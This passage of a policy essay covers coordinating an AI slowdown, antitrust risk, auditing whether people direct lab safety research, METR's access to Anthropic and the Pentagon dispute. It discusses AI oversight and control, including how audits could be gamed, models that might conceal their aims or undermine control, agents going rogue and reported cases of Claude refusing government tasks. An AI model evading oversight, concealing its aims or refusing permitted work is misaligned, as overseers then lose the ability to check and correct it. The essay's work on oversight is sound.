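Labs can also start without proof by taking small steps. A lab that slows down by 10% for a month loses only about three days of its lead if its rivals don't follow, and it can go further if they do. Amodei's offer on evaluators worked this way. Anthropic took a small step first, and OpenAI matched it almost immediately. OpenAI's response is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how far the labs would follow each other, because letting a few outsiders into the office is much easier than giving up months of development.

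### Competition law

Conditional commitments cause a legal problem because each company's restraint depends on its competitors' restraint. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Labs may each decide independently to slow down, but if they agree to do so, a court could treat the agreement much like one between manufacturers to produce less. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without weighing their benefits. For most other agreements, they weigh the harm to competition against any benefits to competition.

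Safety is a weaker defense in an antitrust case than one might expect. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement that barred such agreements. The AI labs would have a better motive than the carmakers, but they too would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

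Of the rules that rival labs could agree on, a cap on the pace of development carries the most antitrust risk, because its purpose is to slow improvement. A requirement that a qualified person examine the safety evidence for each model looks more like an ordinary safety standard, which each lab can meet as fast as it is able. Labs that want to protect human direction therefore have a legal reason to agree on who judges the research and leave the pace to each company. They should also avoid sharing launch dates and computing plans with one another, since doing so can itself support an antitrust case. An outside auditor could collect the records and report only whether each lab had complied.

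On September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers across the country and argue that a slowdown reduces what subscribers get for their money. They object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", not to a lab slowing down by itself.

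The plaintiffs build their case from public statements and press reports. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes their claim that the labs' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for some weeks. The plaintiffs cite the waiver request as evidence that the labs understood the legal risk.

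The only specific commitment that Altman matched that day concerned evaluators, and agreeing with an opinion about AI is not the same as agreeing to slow down. Lehane's statement could be more damaging, depending on what the three companies discussed. If the labs lose, the damages might not hurt them much. Suppose ten million subscribers each paid $20 a month for six months and a court found the service worth 5% less than it would otherwise have been. The damages would be $60 million, or $180 million after the tripling that antitrust law allows. Anthropic alone took in almost a hundred times as much in the third quarter. The plaintiffs also want an injunction, which could stop the labs from coordinating at all and so do more to prevent a slowdown than damages would.

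American labs have several ways to reduce this risk:

- **Petitioning the government.** Competitors may jointly ask for a law or policy, which protects statements like *Pacing the Frontier*.
- **A review by the Justice Department.** Companies can describe a plan and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. A favorable answer doesn't stop consumers from suing.
- **Registering joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages for registered research ventures. It generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members research on their own.
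- **An agreement the government sponsors.** The Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defense.
- **An exemption from Congress.** This would offer the most protection, but Congress would have to pass a law.

Amodei wanted permission for certain conversations that the government would not have had to join. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration's reply, quoted in the title, suggests that they won't get it soon. The labs might do better to ask separately for a narrow waiver, which would be enough for them to agree on who reviews safety research.

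European law offers them less. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin explains, so companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. Its only comparable guidance since then on standards between competitors covers sustainability. A lab that sells in both the US and the EU could get a US waiver and still face a case from the Commission.

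### Developers outside the agreement

In January 2026, Amodei thought a joint slowdown by democratic countries would fail. If their companies slowed down, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he didn't see how anyone could persuade them to stop. By September he wanted governments to try. His earlier objection still applies to a pact among American labs, and Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) lists no Chinese companies among those behind *Pacing the Frontier*. Talks between the US and Chinese governments might later bring Chinese labs into a pact.

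American labs could act before then, but only for a limited time. If they slowed to 60% of their present pace, a three-month lead over Chinese developers would last seven and a half months, as calculated earlier, or five months with a month of the lead kept in reserve.

Signers could include an escape clause that ends the agreement when an outsider gets too close to catching up with them. This would make the agreement less risky to join, but a badly chosen trigger would end it almost at once. On one index of general ability, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out in November. If a clause had released the signers when an outsider was 60 days behind, a lag four days shorter would have triggered it, even though a good score on a public index doesn't mean a developer has the processors to take the lead.

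Open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models, are harder to bring into an agreement. A company that sells access to a closed model can withdraw or fix it. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* notes that developers have very little control over how people use an open model. If an open model were good enough to run AI research by itself, anyone with enough processors could use it that way, whatever its developer had signed. An agreement would therefore have to apply before release, and its signers would need a way to persuade open-weight developers to join.

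Outsiders who depend on copying the leaders would slow down with them. One way to copy is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Willison notes that Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

Labs that don't sign are a smaller problem for an agreement to keep humans directing safety research than for one that limits how fast labs move. A non-signer that automates its safety research doesn't necessarily get a better product, so signers can tolerate it for longer. They would still be exposed to any disaster it caused.

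### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics see the calls for a slowdown as a way for the leading labs to protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

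Whether a slowdown favors the leading labs depends on its form. In October, Google was about seven weeks behind Anthropic and OpenAI. If every lab slowed to 60% of its usual pace, Google would need almost twelve weeks to reach the leaders' present level, and the leaders would have improved further by then. A speed limit like this protects their lead. If the labs instead agreed not to go beyond the best current models for six months, Google would catch up in seven weeks and the leaders would lose their advantage. Amodei's call to slow the pace of improvement is closer to a speed limit, so critics have a point when they say it would favor the leaders.

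Rules about people could favor large companies too. An established lab can hire another fifty experienced reviewers more easily than a new one can. An agreement could limit this advantage by applying only to labs that train models near the frontier, or by letting smaller labs share a pool of outside reviewers.

The critics' case is weaker as an explanation of everyone's motives. Employees of companies well behind the leaders also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Anthropic later delayed its own training run without any promise that rivals would wait. Stan notes that even the plaintiffs in the antitrust case don't allege that the labs' safety concerns are fake. But a sincere chief executive can propose terms that suit the company, which is a good reason not to let the leading labs write the agreement by themselves.

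## How an outsider could check who is in charge

Someone has to be able to check that labs are following any agreement to keep people in charge of safety research. An outsider can easily confirm that an employee approved a result, but it is much harder to find out whether the employee understood the result and would have noticed if it was wrong.

Some staff admit they don't always understand the work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield quote an Anthropic employee on the days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code now and thinks his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". A lab's records could still list both as responsible for their projects.

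### What a lab's own records can show

An outsider could start with a log of who proposed each experiment, who approved it and when. A missing entry suggests that nobody approved the experiment, but a complete log is weak evidence that people directed the research, because the person named may only have picked from an agent's list. The log is more useful if it includes early drafts, because a question a researcher wrote down before any agent worked on the topic probably came from the researcher. A lab could fake these drafts by having staff copy out an agent's suggestions, but many employees would have to go along with it.

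The number of agents per researcher limits how carefully people can judge the results. If one person is responsible for 100 agents and each finishes a result every two hours, that person has 72 seconds for each of the 400 results in an eight-hour day. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption in which hundreds to thousands of agents run and people look only at the exceptions. According to Bodkin and colleagues, he wrote that Anthropic was "pushing toward" this stage.

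A low ratio of agents to researchers proves much less than a high one, since a researcher with five agents may still approve everything without reading it. A lab can also lower the ratio by counting employees who do no research, or by counting an agent and the fifty helpers it starts as one agent. Records of review time are just as easy to inflate, because software can record how long a report was open but not whether anyone was reading it.

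If reviewers never overrule the AI, either its work is very good or they are approving it without checking. A lab could also raise its overrule rate by having its agents add a few bad proposals for people to reject. An auditor would learn more by having reviewers write down their own verdicts before they see the AI's. If these first verdicts differ from the AI's in 25% of cases, but the final verdicts differ in only 2%, the reviewers are mostly deferring to it. They may sometimes be right to defer, so the auditor should ask why they changed their minds.

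Auditors can also plant errors, much as airports test security staff with fake weapons. If reviewers approve 15 of 20 flawed results mixed in with real ones, their approval of the real ones means little. A lab could cheat by finding out which results were fake, so the auditor has to design them and keep them secret. Planted errors are probably the best test of whether people can judge results, but they don't show who chose the research questions.

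An outsider who can see how a lab divides its computing power can check whether safety research gets the share it was promised. Outsiders couldn't check this for OpenAI's 20% pledge. The division doesn't show who directs the research, because a job runs the same way whether a person or an AI agent started it. A lab can also relabel product work as safety work. Still, if the computing power for safety agents triples while the number of reviewers stays the same, an auditor should ask who is reading the extra results.

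Interviews can uncover habits that don't appear in the records, such as approving a week's results all at once on Friday afternoon. But a lab can choose which employees an auditor meets and prepare them beforehand. Whistleblowers are harder to control, as OpenAI found when it became public that the company had fallen short of its pledge.

Whistleblowers can report only what they know, though. An employee who wrongly believes that people are in charge has nothing to report. If AI replaces most of the researchers, fewer people will be able to notice a problem.

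### Metrics for automated research

In their March 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. They define oversight as both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They are most interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

The gap can grow even when people review more. Suppose a lab's agents produce 100 important results a month and people properly review 90 of them, so the gap is 10. If the agents later produce 300 and people review 120, people are reviewing a third more, but the gap has grown to 180. Chan and colleagues count monitoring tools as part of a lab's capacity for oversight, so a lab can close the gap without people, and a small gap doesn't prove that people are directing the research.

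Six of the metrics bear most directly on who is in charge:

| Metric | What it could show | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI advises or decides | Call the AI's decisions recommendations |
| How researchers spend their time | Hours spent on reviewing | Count skimming summaries as review |
| Retrospectives on oversight | Which defects reviewers missed, and for how long | Classify serious defects as minor |
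| AI subversion incidents | How often AI works against the research | Monitor less, and so find less |
| AI permission lists | What agents may do without asking | Require approvals that staff give automatically |
| Number of researchers | Whether there are enough people to review the work | Count people who never review anything |

The easiest of the six for labs to start with are the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, researchers' time and the permission lists. Retrospectives take the most effort but are probably the most informative, because they start from errors that people missed. However, they show a lab that its review was poor only after someone finds a defect, which may have gone into a trained model by then.

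Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. More AI use in high-stakes decisions would worry them more if defects in the AI's work were also increasing. They also suggest that labs share sensitive figures only with auditors or key officials, and that governments might publish industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they wouldn't show a lab whether a particular rival was keeping its promise.

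None of these metrics has a set threshold at which a lab must stop. Bodkin and colleagues ask what value would indicate excessive risk, and point out that Anthropic and OpenAI publish similar figures without naming a limit. They add that an AI can "lead" a task on Epoch AI's scale even when the person who approves the output doesn't understand it.

### Testing whether staff understand their work

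Bodkin and colleagues' alternative is the comprehension audit, which resembles the oral defense of a thesis. Independent auditors follow a lab's research and select a contribution, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the way the lab trains its models. A contribution may consist of hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted its results then have to explain the contribution to the auditors without AI help. Somebody on the team has to understand each key part, but no one person has to understand everything.

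The audit requires the team to thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process they followed, and to know the findings and analysis well. Auditors don't expect the team to know more than the rest of the industry about the inner workings of models or the root causes of their behavior.

A team that fails must stop developing the contribution and hold back any release that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the lab suspends the unit's authority to release anything, rolls back the affected releases and adds safeguards. Teams can appeal. Bodkin and colleagues found no published scheme for frontier AI that makes human understanding a condition for continuing, so nobody knows how well this would work at a lab.

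Bodkin and colleagues have some evidence that human review is getting thinner. In leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code rose while the number of human review comments per line fell, and comments per line were far lower for accounts that run fleets of agents. This is only a rough measure, because good code needs fewer comments, and open-source projects aren't frontier labs. They also expect the prospect of an audit to make staff more careful, citing experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions relied less blindly on automated advice.

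A team could pass an audit without having directed its research. Even if an agent chose the question and judged the answer, the researchers could study the project afterwards and explain it well. To test whether the team directed the work, auditors should also ask which other questions it considered, why it rejected them and what result would have changed its mind. They should give little notice, because a team with a free week could have a model teach it a project that it had approved without understanding.

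The audit applies its most lenient level of understanding to the hardest part of safety research. If an experiment suggests that a model doesn't conceal its aims, the team can pass the audit without knowing why the model behaves as it does, since nobody else knows either. The audit would show that people understand the experiment, but they could still be wrong about the model.

### How many decisions to check

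An auditor can examine a random sample of decisions instead of all of them. If 5% of a lab's decisions about safety research got no real review, an auditor who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one of those failures, whether the lab makes 2,000 decisions a year or 200,000.

This assumes that the checker can always recognize a decision that nobody really reviewed. The numbers are much worse if the people involved can often talk their way through:

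| Unreviewed decisions the checker recognizes | Chance that 60 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 59 |
| Half | 78% | 119 |
| One in five | 45% | 299 |
| One in ten | 26% | 598 |

A lab could hide full automation more effectively by coaching its staff than by forging its logs. An auditor who recognizes only one unreviewed decision in ten needs ten times as many checks as one who recognizes them all, so a few skilled auditors may find more than a large team that works from a checklist.

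Checkers can also wrongly fail decisions that people did review properly. If they do this 2% of the time, an honest lab has a 70% chance of failing at least one of 60 checks. It would fail 1.2 on average, while a lab with 5% unreviewed decisions would fail about four if the checkers caught every unreviewed decision. A single failure is therefore a poor reason for a severe penalty, which supports Bodkin and colleagues' idea of increasing the consequences as failures accumulate.

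A random sample is no more likely to include an important decision than a trivial one. If the one bad decision in 1,000 is to release a dangerous model, a sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including it. Auditors should check every decision to train or release a model and sample the rest. They should also compile the list of decisions themselves, for example from the records of jobs run on the lab's processors, because a lab could leave embarrassing decisions off its own list.

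### METR's access to Anthropic

No outsider is known to have checked in this way whether humans direct a lab's research. METR has come closest with its work at Anthropic, where its access expanded during the autumn of 2026. The three arrangements below come from METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, its October review of a risk report and its November assessment.

| Published | Subject | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
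|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of testing | Could review and edit it |
| October 20 | Anthropic's August report on risks from misaligned models | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| November 5 | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, and did |

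For the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR training metrics, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more than it had expected and kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. An outsider who follows only public launches can't know when a model has started helping to build its successor.

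The journalists Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR asked whether Anthropic's capabilities had started growing faster and how much of that was due to AI. Neither question was about who directs the company's safety research. But checking that would require similar access to internal data and staff, and METR's assessment shows that a lab can provide it.

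METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show why that access matters. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that appeared after the report, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

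Staff surveys would be an easy way to find out who makes the decisions at a lab, but a lab that ran its own survey could frame the questions to suit itself. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that a third party survey or interview employees and managers instead. Even then, employees could misjudge their own work.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) again agreed with the company that the risk was low, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Someone who read only the public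 report would have been too optimistic about monitoring, which an AI-run safety department would depend on.

### What METR could not publish

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment. Cotra says the redacted material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the present acceleration, and Mowshowitz says it also includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could say where redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it.

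Anthropic said it had removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible, because details of what speeds up one lab's research would be valuable to the others. But Anthropic chose what to remove and benefits if unflattering evidence stays secret. METR's right to point out important redactions reduces this problem, since readers at least know that something is missing.

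Outside checks also lack agreed methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to "verify" or "audit" claims about losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and training may only teach models to do well on the available tests.

Auditing human direction is easier than predicting what a model might do, because auditors can check what people did and understood. They can also publish more of what they find. Readers could learn a good deal about a lab from a finding such as "Staff could explain and defend 57 of the 60 decisions we selected", which would not help rivals train a better model. Auditors would still have to keep research details secret, but the evidence readers most need would not be commercially sensitive.

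### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Doubling is the main test for the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The private version was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

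METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but METR thinks these models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

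By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought it already had. The available numbers are consistent with either view, because the interval around METR's main estimate includes values above and below two.

The two sides could also disagree about which baseline to use. The policy's baseline is Anthropic's fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, while METR's is an average that includes a fairly slow period. If the fastest sustained pace was 20% above that average, METR's factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

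The cause is also open to argument. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. The policy requires only that AI be a plausible explanation, so this may be enough to meet the threshold, but a company that wanted to avoid it could argue otherwise.

Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, normally through its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. METR can publish its disagreement but can't make that decision. McCandlish, the officer responsible, agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. That uncertainty benefits the company as long as it can wait for clearer evidence.

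A better rule would state in advance how to treat the uncertainty. METR's interval would have triggered the threshold if only the upper end of an outside estimate had to pass two, but not if the lower end had to as well. A promise of human direction should also state how many failed checks count as a breach, and someone outside the lab should count them.

### Too few auditors

The six companies in the White House Accord have to hire outside auditors by the end of December, so demand for auditors is about to rise sharply. METR's assessment took about two and a half full-time people to cover essentially one subject at one lab. The same level of staffing at all six companies throughout the year would take 15 people.

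Comprehension audits would need more people. If each company has 60 audits a quarter, and two auditors spend three days on each, including preparation, that takes 360 working days a quarter. This is about six full-time people per company, or 36 across all six companies. Adding the kind of work METR does brings the total to around 50.

Fifty people is few compared with the labs' own staff, but they would have to be able to tell whether a researcher really understands frontier safety work. These are the people a human-directed safety team is most likely to run short of, so an auditor who hires them may slow the research the audit is meant to protect.

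Anthropic's conditions for evaluators make the pool smaller still. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise in frontier models, including in how tests of them can go wrong, and shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate. Both conditions are sensible, but many people with that expertise have worked at a lab and may still own its shares. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Neither is an obvious substitute for experienced alignment researchers.

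More money will help only gradually. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the labs, though it accepts free use of their models. It plans to spend new funding on projects including tracking recursive self-improvement, assessing risks and investigating incidents. Auditors could cover more of a lab's records by having AI read them, but an auditor who depended on a model's summary would be in the same position as the staff under audit.

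### Willing labs, unwilling rivals and foreign ones

Nearly all of these checks depend on the lab's cooperation. Anthropic, for example, invited METR in, gave it data and made employees available. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab, even if the lab doesn't pay it. Independence is much easier if the lab commits to several years of access and can't end it after a critical report.

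A rival that refuses to cooperate can block planted errors, comprehension audits and random checks unless the law gives somebody the power to inspect it. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders use public sources to estimate how many researchers a lab has and how it divides its computing power. Such estimates might show, for example, that 40 people supposedly direct the work of many thousands of agents. Outsiders can also question a lab's researchers about their published papers at conferences, which is a crude comprehension audit of the work the lab chose to show. None of these methods would detect a lab that had enough staff but had stopped listening to them.

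Competing labs might accept an auditor if their rivals did too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger that AI agents inside labs go rogue. The study didn't test who directed the labs' research, but it shows that competitors will work with the same evaluator at the same time. A shared auditor could give each lab a verdict on the others without revealing their secrets.

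Outside auditors would have to report quickly. METR published its view of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, 16 weeks later. In the earlier example of a race that might soon end, restraint was worthwhile only if a rival would notice a defection within one quarter, or 13 weeks. Auditors who work at a lab permanently could report sooner than a team that has to arrive, collect data and negotiate over redactions.

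Foreign labs are the hardest to check. A government can watch data centers by satellite and estimate how many chips a company has bought, and these methods may reveal a very large expansion. But a data center looks the same from above whether people or AI agents judge the research inside. Inspectors would need to interview staff privately, and employees in an authoritarian country might not dare to answer honestly. Inspectors would also need records that the host government couldn't alter.

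An agreement between the United States and China would therefore be easier to enforce if it limited something inspectors can count, such as chips or the computing power used in training. Each country could then check who directs the research in its own labs. An American lab that kept people in charge of its safety research would not know whether its Chinese rivals did the same.

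## Government pressure to go faster

The US government can't see who directs the research in Chinese labs, and President Trump wants American labs to stay ahead of them. An American lab that slows down for safety may therefore have to resist pressure from its own government as well as from competitors. In 2026 the government put heavy pressure on Anthropic after it refused a demand, though that demand concerned the military's use of Claude, not the pace of research.

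### Ways to push a lab

| Lever | What it rests on | An actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Buying from a rival | Freedom to choose suppliers | OpenAI's Pentagon deal, February 2026 |
| Excluding a lab from contracts | Two laws on supply-chain risk | Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Compelling supply | The Defense Production Act | Ventilators from General Motors, 2020 |
| Offering computing power and permits | Control of federal land and environmental reviews | Executive order on data centers, July 2025 |
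| Calling delay a gift to an adversary | The president's public platform | Trump's reply to the slowdown calls, September 2026 |

The government needs no special power to buy from a rival lab. Although Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. But losing one customer does a large lab little harm. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, and the company took in that much in little more than a day during the third quarter of 2026.

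Exclusion can do more damage because it also affects a lab's business with other customers. Two laws let the Pentagon keep a supplier's technology out of sensitive systems, even when a contractor provides it. Just Security describes the power as narrow and not meant for imposing sanctions. The government tried to go much further in February 2026, and Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue for the year by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times what the Pentagon agreement could bring in per year.

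The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before others. Trump used it in March 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. According to Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, the act could in theory have let the president compel the use of Claude on the government's terms. Anthropic might have fought such an order, because the act's regulations let a company refuse a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. An order to supply an existing model also wouldn't speed up development of the next one.

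Computing power and permits affect the pace of research more directly. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up reviews of data centers that need more than 100 megawatts and to offer federal land for them. The order didn't set a speed for developing models. But project delays would badly hurt a lab that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure, and officials could cause those delays without mentioning safety.

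The government can use any of these levers without ordering labs to automate. In the stag hunt described earlier, a lab gets 4 points if it and its rival both keep people in charge and 3 if it automates alone. If the government gives the faster lab contracts worth more than one point, or takes more than one point from a lab that keeps people in charge, automating becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

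### What the Pentagon demanded and Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic got a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used special models called Claude Gov. The terms for these models allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a person deciding. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or enforce them by technical means.

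In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't foreseen. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts, not only Anthropic's.

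Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that invoking the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation meant treating it as a threat.

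On February 26 Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei complained to his staff that the deal's safety measures were "safety theater".

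Hegseth formalized the designation under two laws on March 3. It covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services (Mayer Brown, 2026). On March 4, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic two days earlier emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because each law has its own route for appeals. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the other law. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supplies during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department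 of War*.

Lin issued her final ruling on August 27. The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on September 25, ruling 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The law | Covers sabotage by an "adversary" | Covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
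| The danger from Claude | No greater than from any other "black box" model | Its built-in restrictions might stop it when the military needs it |
| Anthropic's chance to respond | Should have come before the measures | Came soon enough afterwards |
| Result | Strikes down the designation and the wider bans | Upholds the exclusion from Pentagon supplies |

The difference in the laws' wording matters because an American company is easier to call "any person" than an adversary. But the judges also read the facts differently. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once, and that a dispute had arisen over its use in an operation abroad. Lin examined a case in which Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the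 operation began with an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the measures that the company didn't object to that use.

In March the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to models once the military was running them, the Pentagon argued instead that a future version could arrive already sabotaged. That risk is harder to rule out, but it applies to any supplier whose models the buyer can't fully inspect.

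The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts, while Lin's ruling protects its business with other agencies and with contractors' civilian operations. The government's own lawyers had retreated from Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists their assurances in the California case, including one that military contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

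On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch.

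### What the dispute means for research policy

The dispute was about permitted uses. The Pentagon didn't ask Anthropic to train models faster, release them sooner or let AI run its safety research. The uses a lab permits don't depend on how much of its safety research it automates. For example, a lab could permit all lawful uses and still have people judge every safety result. The case is therefore poor evidence that the government would punish a lab for slow research.

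The ban came three days after Hegseth's ultimatum, while Anthropic waited 27 days for a temporary court order and six months for a final one. In the meantime, over 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the measures, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another company's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. A smaller lab might have given in before a judge ruled.

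Having a model the government wanted partly protected Anthropic. In April its leaders talked with White House officials about working together on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. A lab with the best model can refuse more government requests than a lab with an average one, just as the market will tolerate more delay from it.

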